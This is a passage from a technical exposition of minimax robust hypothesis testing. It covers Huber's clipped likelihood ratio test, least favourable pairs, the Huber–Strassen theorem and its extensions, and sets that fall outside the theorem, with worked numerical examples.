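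Troffaes (2018), in *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities*, applies the rules to six bets on a coin whose chance of heads is between 0.28 and 0.70. Maximin selects one bet, E-admissibility three and maximality four. A fourth rule, interval dominance, discards a bet only when its highest expected value is below another bet's lowest, and it keeps five. Troffaes sees an advantage in E-admissibility, maximality and interval dominance because their selections shrink as the credal set does. Maximin usually picks a single option even when nothing is known about the probabilities.

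### Why testing settled on the worst case

A method that returns four acceptable tests is hard to use when someone needs only one. Limiting the upper size also naturally extends Neyman and Pearson's aim of keeping the false rejection rate below α whatever the true distribution is.

Computation is another reason to use the worst-case criterion. Hable (2007), in *Data-Based Decisions under Imprecise Probability and Least Favorable Models*, accepts that several criteria are reasonable and adopts this one. Decision problems with data are often too hard to solve directly, but under the worst-case criterion a least favourable pair, when one exists, replaces each set with a single distribution.

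One criticism of this choice is that worst-case tests can be too cautious. Schervish and colleagues also object that maximin can reverse a preference between two options when each is mixed with the same third option, and that this leads to incoherent choices in some problems with several stages.

In 1999 Augustin wrote that research on counterparts of least favourable pairs for other ways of ordering error intervals was still at an early stage. Decision theorists have since compared the orderings themselves in some detail, but recent work on testing has mostly judged tests by their worst-case errors. Larsson and colleagues, Kania and colleagues, and *From Asymptotic to Finite-Sample Minimax Robust Hypothesis Testing* (2026) all use this criterion. Kaido and Zhang depart from it slightly in one extension, which maximises a weighted average of guaranteed powers over several alternatives, though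 each power in the average is still a minimum over a set.

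## Huber's clipped likelihood ratio test

For independent observations, the classical test multiplies their likelihood ratios and rejects the null hypothesis when the product is large. For a test of N(0,1) against N(1,1) at level 0.05 with ten observations, it rejects N(0,1) when the sum of the observations exceeds 1.645 × √10 ≈ 5.20.

Now suppose that each observation has a 5 per cent chance of coming from somewhere else, and that somewhere else produces huge values, say 1000. One of these is enough to push the sum past 5.20. The chance that none of the ten is contaminated is 0.95^10 = 0.599, and then the test still rejects 5 per cent of the time. The probability of rejecting a true null is therefore

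0.401 + 0.599 × 0.05 = 0.431.

The figure rises to 0.93 with fifty observations. Power can also fall, because a single value of −1000 prevents rejection. With ten observations, contamination can cut the test's power from 0.94 to 0.56.

The deviation need not look like gross error. *A note on robust hypothesis testing* (Devroye, Gyorfi and Lugosi, 2002) gives an example of testing a standard normal distribution against a standard Cauchy, a bell-shaped curve with very heavy tails. If the data are normal with a little Cauchy noise added, the likelihood test chooses the Cauchy with probability tending to one as the sample grows. This happens however small the noise is, even though the total variation distance between the noisy and clean distributions shrinks to zero with the noise. The test fails because the log-likelihood under the normal falls with the square of the observation, and the average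 square of Cauchy noise is infinite.

Huber (1965), in *A Robust Version of the Probability Ratio Test*, observed that the likelihood ratio test is not robust because a single factor close to zero or infinity can outweigh all the others in the product. He limited every factor to a fixed range before multiplying, and proved that for two kinds of neighbourhood the resulting test has the best possible worst-case performance.

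### The construction

The assumed distributions P0 and P1 have densities p0 and p1, and r(x) = p1(x)/p0(x) is the ordinary likelihood ratio. Each hypothesis is a contamination neighbourhood. The null contains every distribution of the form (1−ε)P0 + εH, and the alternative every distribution of the form (1−ε)P1 + εH, where H can be any distribution.

We want the member of each set that makes the two hypotheses hardest to tell apart. The null's contamination does the most harm where r is large, because there it makes null data look like alternative data. Huber's null density adds just enough there to keep the ratio from rising above a constant c''. His alternative density does the same at the other end, where r is small, with a constant c':

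q0(x) = (1−ε) · max( p0(x), p1(x)/c'' )

q1(x) = (1−ε) · max( p1(x), c'·p0(x) )

Where r is below c'', q0 is the assumed density multiplied by 1−ε, with no contamination. Where r is above c'', contamination raises q0 to (1−ε)p1/c''.

The constants have to make q0 and q1 integrate to 1, which gives one equation for each:

P0[r < c''] + P1[r ≥ c'']/c'' = 1/(1−ε)

P1[r > c'] + c'·P0[r ≤ c'] = 1/(1−ε)

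The density q0 then belongs to the null set because it is never below (1−ε)p0 and the excess integrates to ε. Dividing the excess by ε gives the contaminating density.

The left side of the equation for c'' falls as c'' rises. At c'' = 1 it equals 1 + D, where D is the total variation distance between P0 and P1, and for the two normals it approaches 1 as c'' grows. A solution above 1 therefore exists exactly when ε is below D/(1+D). For the two normals this bound is 0.277, the overlap threshold found earlier. A similar argument shows that the equation for c' has a solution below 1 under the same condition.

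Dividing q1 by q0 leaves three cases. Where r is above c'' the p1 terms cancel and the ratio is c''. Where r is below c' the p0 terms cancel and it is c'. In between it is r. So

q1(x)/q0(x) = max( c', min( c'', r(x) ) ),

and the test is the Neyman–Pearson test of q0 against q1, which uses this clipped ratio. If the two hypotheses have different contamination shares, ε0 and ε1, the survey by Fauß and colleagues shows that the middle part also picks up a factor (1−ε1)/(1−ε0).

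In the earlier three-outcome example with 10 per cent contamination, the equation for c'' is 0.9 + 0.6/c'' = 1/0.9, so c'' = 2.84, which matches the ratio already found for outcome c.

### Why these two densities are the worst cases

Q0 and Q1 are the distributions with densities q0 and q1, and s is the clipped ratio. The claim is that no distribution in the null set gives large values of s a higher probability than Q0 does.

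Take a threshold t between c' and c'', and let A be the event that s is at least t. This is the same event as r ≥ t. For any member of the null set,

(1−ε)P0(A) + εH(A) ≤ (1−ε)P0(A) + ε,

because H(A) cannot exceed 1. Outside A, r is below t and so below c'', which means that Q0 has no contamination there. All of its contamination is inside A, so Q0 gives A exactly (1−ε)P0(A) + ε, the largest value allowed. If t is at or below c', the event s ≥ t is certain. If t is above c'', it is impossible. In both cases every member of the set agrees.

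The same argument with the hypotheses exchanged shows that no member of the alternative set makes small values of s more probable than Q1 does.

The likelihood ratio test of Q0 against Q1 at level α has upper size α, attained under Q0, and its guaranteed power is its power under Q1. Any other test with upper size at most α also has size at most α under Q0, so by the Neyman–Pearson lemma it has no more power under Q1 than the likelihood ratio test. The other test's guaranteed power is at most its power under Q1, so the clipped test is a maximin test. This holds for every α because c' and c'' depend on ε but not on α.

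### The contaminated normal example

For N(0,1) against N(1,1), the likelihood ratio is r(x) = exp(x − 1/2). With ε = 0.05, the solution is c'' = 2.587, which r reaches at x = 1.45. This can be checked from P0(X < 1.45) = 0.9265 and P1(X > 1.45) = 0.3262, since 0.9265 + 0.3262/2.587 = 1.0526 = 1/0.95. By symmetry, c' = 1/2.587 = 0.387, which r reaches at x = −0.45.

An observation of 6 has an ordinary likelihood ratio of exp(5.5), about 245. The clipped test replaces this ratio with 2.587, the same value it gives an observation of 1.45.

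The range narrows quickly as ε grows:

| ε | Range of the clipped ratio | Observations that keep their ordinary ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.206 to 4.85 | −1.08 to 2.08 |
| 0.05 | 0.387 to 2.59 | −0.45 to 1.45 |
| 0.10 | 0.536 to 1.87 | −0.12 to 1.12 |
| 0.20 | 0.796 to 1.26 | 0.27 to 0.73 |

On a logarithmic scale, the test limits x − 1/2 to between −0.95 and 0.95. *Short course on robust statistics* (Loh, 2025) presents Huber's 1964 result that the same operation gives the estimator of a contaminated normal's centre with the smallest worst-case variance. Huber's paper on testing grew out of his 1964 paper.

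The outliers in q0 are moderate. For ε = 0.05, they all lie above 1.45 and average about 2.4, and fewer than one in a hundred exceed 4. Fauß and colleagues stress that the most misleading observations in a testing problem are those that look like ordinary data from the other hypothesis, and they compare such contamination to a faulty sensor that hovers around a slightly wrong value. The clipped test treats all outliers above 1.45 the same, but the shape of q0 matters for the optimality proof, because no other test can do better against q0 than the clipped test.

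### One observation at level 0.05

Under Q0, x is at least 1.45 with probability 0.95 × 0.0735 + 0.05 = 0.1198. Always rejecting there would give an upper size of 0.12, above the 0.05 level. The clipped ratio is the same for every x above 1.45, so the Neyman–Pearson test treats these observations as equally strong evidence and rejects for each with probability 0.05/0.1198 = 0.417.

The clipped test has guaranteed power 0.417 × 0.95 × 0.3262 = 0.129. This equals 2.587 times its size of 0.05, because the region above 1.45 is 2.587 times as probable under Q1 as under Q0. The classical test has power 0.26 on clean data, but its upper size is 0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.0975.

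Randomising between x = 1.5 and x = 6 with the same coin looks absurd, and one would like to reject outright for very large x. With ε equal to α this is impossible. For any test φ, the largest rejection probability under the null is

(1−ε) · E[φ] + ε · (largest value of φ),

where E[φ] is the expectation under P0, because all the contamination may fall where φ is highest. A non-randomised test has φ = 1 on its rejection region, so contamination alone uses up the whole 0.05. If the region has any probability under N(0,1), the upper size exceeds 0.05. If it has none, as with a single point, the upper size is exactly 0.05, but the region also has no probability under N(1,1) and the guaranteed power is zero. When ε is greater than α, even a single point is too much. The only way out is to keep φ below 1 everywhere, and 0.417 is the best height.

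With ε = 0.01 the problem does not arise. The best test at level 0.05 simply rejects when x is at least 1.75.

A second observation also removes the need to randomise. With ε = 0.05, the product of two clipped ratios is at most 2.587², and under Q0 it reaches that maximum with probability 0.1198², or 0.014. The cutoff then falls among values that each have probability zero. Fauß and colleagues expect randomisation to matter mainly for small samples and large neighbourhoods, and they take strong dependence on it as a sign that the sets are too big.

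### Any number of observations

The test for n observations multiplies the clipped ratios s(x1), …, s(xn). The proof above covers a single observation, but it extends easily to n.

For one observation and any t, the probability that s ≥ t is at least as large under Q0 as under any distribution in the null set. We can therefore generate X from any chosen member of the set and Y from Q0 together so that s(Y) ≥ s(X), for example by drawing a single random number between 0 and 1 and using the corresponding quantiles of s under the two distributions as s(X) and s(Y). If we do this independently n times, the product of the s values is always at least as large for the sample from Q0, so it is at least as likely to exceed any cutoff.

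The upper size of the n-observation test is therefore its size when all the observations come from Q0, and its guaranteed power is its power when they all come from Q1. The Neyman–Pearson lemma again shows that no test with the same upper size has greater guaranteed power. Each observation may come from a different member of the neighbourhood, as in *Discriminability of Robust Test Under Heavy Contamination*. According to *From Asymptotic to Finite-Sample Minimax Robust Hypothesis Testing*, any pair that is least favourable in this sense for one observation is least favourable for every sample size.

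Suppose nine of ten observations are 0 and one is 6. The classical test rejects the null because their sum, 6, exceeds 5.20. The unclipped likelihood ratio is exp(−4.5) × 245, about 2.7 in favour of the alternative. Clipping replaces the factor of 245 with 2.587, so the product becomes exp(−4.5) × 2.587 = 0.029, about 35 to 1 in favour of the null. A few more outliers could still reverse this result, but each can multiply the product by at most 2.587.

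Huber proposed the same clipping for sequential tests, which stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. Saha and Ramdas (2024) point out in *Huber-robust likelihood ratio tests for composite nulls and alternatives* that he did not say how to set the stopping thresholds for a chosen significance level.

### Total variation balls

A member of a total variation ball can remove probability as well as add it, so both ends of each density change. Where r is above c'', the least favourable densities share out the total p0 + p1 in the ratio 1 to c'':

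q0 = (p0 + p1)/(1 + c''), q1 = c''·(p0 + p1)/(1 + c'').

Where r is below c', they do the same with c' in place of c''. In between, q0 = p0 and q1 = p1, with no factor 1−ε. The equation for c'' now requires that q0 gain exactly ε in the upper region,

( P1[r > c''] − c''·P0[r > c''] ) / (1 + c'') = ε,

and the equation for c' requires that q0 lose exactly ε in the lower one. Vallinayagam, Pensia and Jog (2026), in *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing*, set out these formulas next to those for contamination, with the ratio the other way up.

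The proof is nearly the same. Every member of the null ball gives an event A probability at most P0(A) + ε. When t is between c' and c'', the event A = {r ≥ t} contains the whole upper region and none of the lower one, so Q0 gives it probability exactly P0(A) + ε. The resulting ratio is again max(c', min(c'', r)). In the normal example with ε = 0.05, the limits are about 0.44 and 2.26, and the guaranteed power with one observation at level 0.05 drops from 0.129 to 0.113, because the ball is the larger set.

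Vallinayagam and colleagues add a third case, in which data can go missing selectively but no false data are added. The true density is then at most 1+ε times the assumed one at every point. The least favourable pair again gives a clipped ratio, but for the two normals with ε = 0.05 the upper limit is about 4.93. This makes sense because selective loss cannot create an outlier where the assumed density is tiny. Huber and Volker Strassen had already determined in 1973 which sets have such a pair in general.

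In all these cases the limits come from equations that rarely have a closed-form solution. This is a minor nuisance for one-dimensional normals, but Devroye and colleagues consider it a drawback for data with many dimensions and propose a cruder test for total variation balls. Their test finds the region where one assumed density exceeds the other, computes the share of observations that fall there, and picks the hypothesis whose predicted share is closer to the observed one. For our two normals, this means choosing the alternative when more than half of the observations exceed 1/2. The test doesn't require solving for limits, and its error probability falls exponentially with the sample size as long as the true distribution stays a fixed margin inside its ball. Its worst-case error is no lower than that of the clipped test, but it is easier to apply.

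The clipping limits depend on ε, and a test designed for a slightly too small ε can fail completely. Vallinayagam and colleagues construct distributions on three points for which the two worst-case error probabilities of such a test add up to nearly 1 in large samples.

### Clipping is not discarding

Loh lists reasons to distrust discarding suspicious observations and then running the classical test, instead of clipping: outliers are hard to recognise without a robust estimate to start from, several outliers can hide one another, and wrong decisions about which values to drop leave data that are no longer normal. In a sample of ten, for example, no observation can be more than 2.85 sample standard deviations from the sample mean, because an extreme value also inflates the standard deviation, so the common rule of dropping anything beyond three standard deviations would never drop anything.

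In our example the standard deviation is known, so we could discard every observation beyond ±3. But an outlier at 2.99 would still contribute a likelihood ratio of exp(2.49), about 12, whereas the clipped test would limit it to 2.587. Most of the worst-case outliers lie below 3, so the rule would keep them. It would also discard useful evidence, since a value above 3 is 17 times as probable under N(1,1) as under N(0,1).

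Clipping keeps the observation of 6, which still favours the alternative, but only as much as an observation of 1.45 would. Huber adds that the few discordant values are worth examining rather than deleting, because they may be the best guide to improving the model.

Huber called his procedure censoring, but Fauß and colleagues use that word only for setting an observation's likelihood ratio to 1, which amounts to ignoring the observation. A worst-case test can also censor in this sense when the sets are density bands. It ignores observations whose ordinary ratio is close to 1, because small errors in the model could account for the little evidence they seem to provide.

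## Least favourable pairs and the Huber–Strassen theorem

Huber's proof that the clipped test is maximin uses only two properties of Q0 and Q1. Q0 makes large likelihood ratios at least as probable as any other member of the null set does, and Q1 makes them no more probable than any other member of the alternative set does. Any pair with these properties gives a maximin test, whatever form the sets take.

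### Two inequalities at every threshold

Take Q0 from the null set M0 and Q1 from the alternative set M1, and write s(x) = q1(x)/q0(x) for their likelihood ratio. They are a least favourable pair if, for every threshold t ≥ 0,

P(s > t) ≤ Q0(s > t) for every P in M0 (the size inequality),

P(s > t) ≥ Q1(s > t) for every P in M1 (the power inequality).

Q0 gives every event of the form s > t its upper probability under the null, and Q1 gives it its lower probability under the alternative. Augustin compares this to negotiating with two parties, where convincing the hardliner in each party convinces all its members. Fauß and colleagues point out that the ratio of the two distributions defines these events, while the distributions also supply the events' probabilities. We therefore cannot tell whether Q0 is least favourable without knowing Q1.

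The Neyman–Pearson test φ of Q0 against Q1 at level α rejects when s > k, and with probability γ when s = k. Its rejection probability under any distribution P is

(1−γ) · P(s > k) + γ · P(s ≥ k).

The size inequality applies directly to the event s > k. It also applies to s ≥ k, because that event is the limit of the events s > t as t rises to k. So no member of M0 gives φ a higher rejection probability than Q0 does, and φ has upper size α. Similarly, the power inequality implies that the guaranteed power of φ is its power under Q1. As in Huber's argument, the Neyman–Pearson lemma implies that no other test with upper size at most α has more power under Q1. A test's guaranteed power never exceeds its power under Q1, so φ is a maximin test. *Beyond least-favorable distribution pairs* (2026) looks for tests that do not rest on such a pair, but still treats this reduction as the classical principle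 of the field.

For one fixed level, the proof uses the inequalities only at the threshold k. Requiring them at every threshold makes the same pair work at every level and, as in Huber's problem, for any number of independent observations. If M0 and M1 overlap, a distribution in both sets can serve as both Q0 and Q1, with a ratio of 1 everywhere.

### The three-outcome example

In the example with P0 = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), P1 = (0.1, 0.3, 0.6) and 10 per cent contamination, the closest members of the two sets, Q0 and Q1, are also a least favourable pair. Q0 puts all of the null's contamination on c, the strongest evidence for the alternative, and Q1 puts all of the alternative's on a.

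| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q0 | 0.54 | 0.27 | 0.19 |
| Q1 | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.54 |
| s = Q1/Q0 | 0.35 | 1 | 2.84 |

The ratio s is largest at c and smallest at a, so the only events of the form s > t, apart from the empty event and the certain one, are "c" and "b or c".

| Rejection region | Upper probability under the null | Under Q0 | Lower probability under the alternative | Under Q1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
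| c | 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 | 0.54 |
| b or c | 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.46 | 0.27 + 0.19 = 0.46 | 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 | 0.27 + 0.54 = 0.81 |

Both inequalities hold with equality where required, so the pair is least favourable. Q0 is not the worst case for every event, since outcome b alone can have probability 0.37 under the null but has only 0.27 under Q0. The pair is still least favourable because no Neyman–Pearson test between Q0 and Q1 rejects on b more readily than on c.

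For α up to 0.19, the maximin test rejects only on c, with probability α/0.19, and its guaranteed power is 2.84α. For α between 0.19 and 0.46, it always rejects on c and sometimes on b, and its guaranteed power is α + 0.35. At level 0.30, for example, it rejects on b with probability 0.11/0.27 = 0.41, and its guaranteed power is 0.65.

Contamination of 10 per cent raises the smallest possible sum of the two errors from 0.50 to 0.65, and rejecting only on c attains the smallest sum in both cases. A test that ignores the data has a sum of 1, so contamination reduces the best test's improvement on guessing from 0.50 to 0.35.

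### The theorem of 1973

Volker Strassen proved in 1964 that least favourable pairs exist for belief functions on finite spaces, and a year later he recognised that two-monotonicity is enough. Meanwhile, Huber had found a least favourable pair for contamination neighbourhoods by what Augustin calls a guess. Huber and Strassen (1973) combined the two results in *Minimax Tests and the Neyman-Pearson Lemma for Capacities*.

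Their theorem concerns observations in a Polish space, which is a complete metric space with a countable dense subset. Finite sets, the real line and ordinary n-dimensional space all qualify. Each hypothesis must consist of every distribution that gives each event A a probability of at most U(A), where U satisfies these conditions:

- U is 0 for the empty event and 1 for the certain event, and it never falls when an event is enlarged.
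- If events grow towards A, their upper probabilities rise to U(A).
- If closed events shrink towards F, their upper probabilities fall to U(F).
- U(A∪B) + U(A∩B) ≤ U(A) + U(B) for all events A and B.

Under these conditions a least favourable pair exists, so the maximin tests are ordinary Neyman–Pearson tests between two fixed distributions. Substituting U(A) = 1 − L(not A) turns the inequality for unions and intersections into two-monotonicity of L. Huber and Strassen call a U with these properties an alternating capacity of order 2. On a finite space the two limit conditions hold automatically.

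*On the Huber-Strassen Theorem* (Buja, 1986) gives a short proof that contamination neighbourhoods and total variation balls are two-monotone. For every nonempty event A, their upper probability has the form U(A) = f(P(A)), where P is the central distribution and f is a concave function, such as f(y) = min(1, (1−ε)y + ε) for contamination. P(A∩B) and P(A∪B) have the same sum as P(A) and P(B) but are at least as far apart. Since f is concave, its total over the more spread-out pair is no larger, so f(P(A∩B)) + f(P(A∪B)) ≤ f(P(A)) + f(P(B)), as two-monotonicity requires.

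The same reasoning applies to selectively missing data, where f(y) = min(1, (1+ε)y). Vallinayagam and colleagues used the theorem to show that a pair exists for this case before deriving its formula, and they are surprised that nobody had done so in the sixty years since Huber's paper.

### Why one distribution can be worst for a whole chain

A least favourable Q0 has to attain the upper probability of every event s > t at once. These events are nested. For each event, some member of the set attains or approaches the upper probability by definition. The definition does not guarantee that a single member does so for all the events, but two-monotonicity does.

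Two-monotonicity means that adding an outcome to a large event raises the upper probability by no more than adding it to a smaller event inside the large one. On a finite space, list the outcomes as x1, x2, …, xn, let Ai be the event that contains the first i of them, and define

Q(xi) = U(Ai) − U(Ai−1).

These numbers add up to U(Ai) along the chain, so Q attains the upper probability of every Ai. To show that Q belongs to the set, we need Q(B) ≤ U(B) for every event B. We build B by adding its outcomes in the order of the list. When we add xi, the outcomes already added lie in Ai−1, so the upper probability rises by at least U(Ai) − U(Ai−1), which is Q(xi). Summing these increases gives U(B) ≥ Q(B).

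In the three-outcome example, the chain "c", "b or c", "any outcome" has upper probabilities 0.19, 0.46 and 1 under the null. The successive increases, 0.19, 0.27 and 0.54, are the Q0 probabilities of c, b and a. The lower probabilities under the alternative, 0.54, 0.81 and 1, give Q1 in the same way.

The construction also shows why the theorem needs each hypothesis to contain every distribution within the bounds. Walley's football triangle, in which a win is at least as likely as a draw and a draw at least as likely as a loss, does not meet this requirement. The upper probability of a draw is 1/2 and that of "draw or loss" is 2/3, so the construction gives a draw 1/2, a loss 1/6 and a win 1/3. The triangle excludes this distribution because a draw would be more likely than a win. The only member with a draw probability of 1/2 is (1/2, 1/2, 0), which gives "draw or loss" only 1/2, so no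 member attains both upper probabilities.

It may look circular to build the pair from a chain that the pair itself defines. We can find the chain without the pair, however. For each t, look for the rejection region A that minimises

t · U0(A) + (1 − L1(A)),

the sum of the worst-case errors when a false rejection counts t times as much as a miss. If A is best at t and B is best at a higher value t′, the inequality for unions and intersections implies that A∩B is also best at t′. We can therefore choose the best regions so that they shrink as t rises. In the example, a belongs to the best region until t reaches 0.35, b until it reaches 1 and c until it reaches 2.84, and these are the three likelihood ratios. If several outcomes leave the region at the same t, the proof needs a further argument to divide the probability among them so that they all have the same ratio.

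### The real line and Buja's repair

The theorem as published did not cover contamination on the real line, which Huber had solved by hand eight years earlier. Contamination there violates the condition on shrinking closed events. The closed intervals [n, ∞) shrink to the empty event as n grows, but contamination can lie arbitrarily far out, so each interval has an upper probability of at least ε, while the empty event has upper probability 0. Total variation balls fail the condition for the same reason.

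On a compact space this cannot happen, because a decreasing sequence of closed events with empty intersection is eventually empty. Huber and Strassen therefore restricted these examples to compact spaces. Several statisticians then proved versions for the real line under extra regularity conditions.

Buja removed the restriction by changing the topology, the notion of which points are close together. A test depends on the probabilities of events, not on distances between observations. By a theorem of Kuratowski, the real line can be matched one to one with the interval from 0 to 1 so that their measurable events correspond exactly. If we call two real numbers close when their partners in the interval are close, the space becomes compact, while the events and their probabilities stay the same.

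Events that shrink to a nonempty set cause no difficulty, because the contamination can be placed on that set. All the conditions of the theorem therefore hold. Buja suspected that a proof without topology should exist, because the definition of these neighbourhoods does not use a topology, but a referee was sceptical.

### Closest under every divergence

Least favourable distributions should be hard to tell apart, so we might look for them by minimising a distance between the two sets. The usual distances in this field are f-divergences,

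D(P1, P0) = ∫ f(p1/p0) · p0 dx,

where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. They include the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the Hellinger distance and the total variation distance. Huber and Strassen found that a least favourable pair minimises all of them at once.

Fauß and colleagues explain the connection through the weighted overlap of two densities, W(λ) = ∫ min(p0, λp1) dx. This is the smallest sum of errors for testing P0 against P1 when a miss counts λ times as much as a false rejection. Let (Q0, Q1) be a least favourable pair, and consider the best test of Q0 against Q1 for a given λ. This test's errors are no larger under any other P0 in M0 and P1 in M1, and the best test for P0 and P1 does at least as well. So the least favourable pair maximises W at every λ. Every f-divergence with a twice-differentiable f is an integral over λ of min(1, λ) − W(λ), weighted by the second derivative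 of f, which is never negative. The least favourable pair therefore minimises all these divergences.

The converse holds when the sets are convex. If the size inequality failed for some P and t, mixing a little of P into Q0 would increase the overlap at λ = 1/t, or at a value just below it if s equals t with positive probability. So a pair that maximises the overlap at every λ must satisfy the size inequality, and a similar argument gives the power inequality. Bednarski (1982) describes the result as the existence of a least informative pair for any two sets of this kind. At every level, the best test between the members of this pair has no more power than the best test between any other two distributions, one from each set.

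Minimising a single distance may not be enough to find a least favourable pair. For the two contaminated normals, we could put the null's contamination anywhere above 1/2, provided the null density stays below the alternative density. Every such null distribution has the same total variation distance from Q1, but only the one that limits the likelihood ratio to 2.587 is least favourable at every threshold. The others are least favourable only when both errors have equal weight.

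According to *Neighborhoods as Nuisance Parameters?* (2014), contamination neighbourhoods and total variation balls can have more than one least favourable pair, but the likelihood ratio and its distribution under each hypothesis are the same for every pair, so all pairs lead to the same tests. Hellinger balls have no least favourable pair.

*Density Decomposition in Dual-Modular Optimization* (2025) derives a pair of the same kind from combinatorial optimisation. The two distributions in the pair are closest under every divergence that processing the data cannot increase. The result doesn't extend to more than two hypotheses. *Minimax Optimal Procedures for Joint Detection and Estimation* (2026) notes that no set of distributions jointly minimises all the corresponding measures in that case, so a statistician has to fix the error weights first and then find the distributions that are worst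 for those weights.

### Computing the pair

The theorem guarantees a pair without providing one. Explicit formulas exist for particular neighbourhoods, among them *From Asymptotic to Finite-Sample Minimax Robust Hypothesis Testing*'s for total variation balls of different radii. For finite sets of outcomes, Kaido and Zhang turn the divergence result into a general method. They choose p0 and p1 to minimise

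Σ (p0(x) + p1(x)) · ln( (p0(x) + p1(x)) / p0(x) ),

subject to P0(A) ≥ L0(A) and P1(A) ≥ L1(A) for every event A. The objective is convex and the constraints are linear, so standard software solves the problem reliably. One divergence is enough here because its weights are positive at every λ. If a least favourable pair exists, any other minimiser must match its overlap at every λ, and is then least favourable too. If no such pair exists, the programme still returns two distributions, but they need not give a maximin test at any particular level.

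The number of constraints can be a problem, since 20 outcomes have more than a million events, but often most of the constraints are redundant. For a contamination neighbourhood, one constraint per outcome suffices, because a distribution belongs to the set exactly when it gives each outcome at least 1−ε times its assumed probability. Kaido and Zhang keep only a smaller class of events whose constraints imply the rest. Augustin's method for finite spaces uses linear programming and does not depend on the type of set.

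For density bands with lower edge l(x) and upper edge u(x), Fauß and colleagues give equations that the pair must satisfy:

q0 = min( u0, max( c0·q1, l0 ) )

q1 = min( u1, max( c1·q0, l1 ) )

The density q0 equals a fixed multiple of q1 wherever that multiple lies within q0's band, and elsewhere it equals the nearer bound of the band. The same holds for q1 relative to q0. Each equation contains the solution of the other, so we have to solve them together, choosing the constants c0 and c1 so that both densities integrate to 1.

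Contamination is the special case with l = (1−ε)p and no upper bound. In the three-outcome example, both constants are 0.35, so q0 is 0.35 × 0.54 ≈ 0.19 at c and equals its lower bound at a and b.

A band is also a contamination neighbourhood with a limit on the outlier density. In one example, Fauß and colleagues use bounds of 0.75 and 1.2 times a normal density. This is 25 per cent contamination in which the outlier density is at most 0.45/0.25 = 1.8 times the normal density. Such a band is a natural model when the whole curve is slightly uncertain but wild values are impossible. It also avoids the difficulty with the real line, because the upper bound leaves little probability for the far tails.

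### What the necessity theorem proves

Huber and Strassen add that their condition is "in a certain sense also necessary". On a finite space, suppose that a set M0 of null distributions contains every distribution within its bounds, and that for every simple alternative Q outside M0, some member of M0 forms a least favourable pair with Q. Then the lower probability of M0 is two-monotone.

Lembcke (1988), in *The necessity of strongly subadditive capacities for Neyman-Pearson minimax tests*, extended this to weakly compact sets on Polish spaces. Weak compactness roughly means that sequences of members cannot escape from the set in the limit. Lembcke assumed that for every distribution Q, the set has a member P such that the Neyman–Pearson tests between P and Q, based on one version of their likelihood ratio, are maximin for the whole set against Q at every level. He proved that the set then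 has a two-monotone lower probability and contains every distribution within its bounds.

The theorem is about one null set and all possible alternatives. A least favourable pair for one particular alternative can exist without two-monotonicity, as the football triangle illustrates. If the triangle is the null and the alternative is a loss with probability one, the least favourable null distribution is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), because it gives a loss the largest probability the triangle allows.

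There is no least favourable pair for the alternative (0.1, 0.6, 0.3) for win, draw and loss. Relative to every member of the triangle, a win has the lowest likelihood ratio, so a least favourable member would have to give "draw or loss" its upper probability of 2/3. Only (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) does. Relative to that member, a draw has the highest ratio, 1.8, so the member would also have to give a draw its upper probability of 1/2, but it gives a draw only 1/3. The necessity theorem guarantees that some such alternative exists, because the triangle does not contain every distribution within its bounds, but it does not identify the alternatives for which a pair does exist.

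Augustin reports that statisticians nevertheless took the theorem to rule out anything more general than two-monotone sets, and worked almost exclusively with those sets for twenty-five years. Augustin (1999) calls that reading erroneous in the longer version of the paper, *Neyman-Pearson Testing under Interval Probability by Globally Least Favorable Pairs*. The restriction mattered because two-monotonicity has little to recommend it apart from convenience. Walley concluded in 1981 that no argument from rationality supports it, and simple models such as a normal distribution whose mean lies in an interval violate it, though Augustin shows that even these can have least favourable pairs.

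## Sets to which the Huber–Strassen theorem does not apply

The Huber–Strassen theorem covers hypotheses that contain every distribution within two-monotone event bounds. It does not cover many natural sets, such as the mixtures of two known distributions, or all distributions close to a model in relative entropy (the Kullback–Leibler divergence). Such hypotheses can still have a least favourable pair. If they don't, a best test usually still exists at each level, but the distributions hardest to tell apart may change with the level or the number of observations.

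### A worst case that changes with the level

Suppose a supplier fills orders from two machines in an unknown proportion. Each item has grade 1, 2 or 3, with probabilities A = (0.1, 0.5, 0.4) for one machine and B = (0.3, 0.1, 0.6) for the other. We grade one item. Under the null hypothesis it comes from this supplier, so the null set is the segment between A and B. Under the alternative it comes from a rival supplier, whose grade probabilities are (0.5, 0.3, 0.2).

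Grade 1 has the highest likelihood ratio against A (5, compared with 0.6 for grade 2 and 0.5 for grade 3). Grade 2 has the highest against B (3, compared with 1.67 for grade 1 and 0.33 for grade 3). At level 0.25, the best test against A alone always rejects on grade 1 and rejects 30 per cent of the time on grade 2, but its size under B is 0.33. The best test against B alone always rejects on grade 2 and rejects 50 per cent of the time on grade 1, but its size under A is 0.55.

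The mixture 0.154A + 0.846B, which is (0.269, 0.162, 0.569), resolves the conflict. Grades 1 and 2 have the same likelihood ratio against it, 1.857, so the Neyman–Pearson lemma does not determine how to divide the rejections between them. Rejecting with probability 0.714 on grade 1 and 0.357 on grade 2 gives a power of 0.464 and a size of exactly 0.25 under both A and B, and so under every mixture of them. Any test with upper size 0.25 has size at most 0.25 under this mixture, so by the lemma its power is at most 0.464.

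At level 0.4 this no longer works, because a test with equal sizes under A and B would have to reject with probability 1.14 on grade 1. The worst member is now A. The best test against A always rejects on grade 1 and rejects 60 per cent of the time on grade 2, and its size under B is only 0.36. The worst member changes from the mixture to A at level 0.35, and no member of the segment is worst both below and above that level.

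The theorem would apply if we replaced the segment with all distributions that have the same event bounds: 0.1 to 0.3 for grade 1, 0.1 to 0.5 for grade 2 and 0.4 to 0.6 for grade 3. In this larger set, (0.3, 0.3, 0.4) is the worst case at every level. The two machines cannot produce it, since only A gives grade 3 a probability as low as 0.4, and A gives grade 1 only 0.1. Guarding against it costs power:

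| Level | Worst member of the segment | Guaranteed power, segment | Guaranteed power, larger set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.154A + 0.846B | 0.464 | 0.417 |
| 0.40 | A | 0.680 | 0.600 |

Augustin points out that if the larger set's least favourable pair lies in the original sets, it is also least favourable for them. Here (0.3, 0.3, 0.4) lies outside the segment, so the shortcut fails.

### Pairs without two-monotonicity

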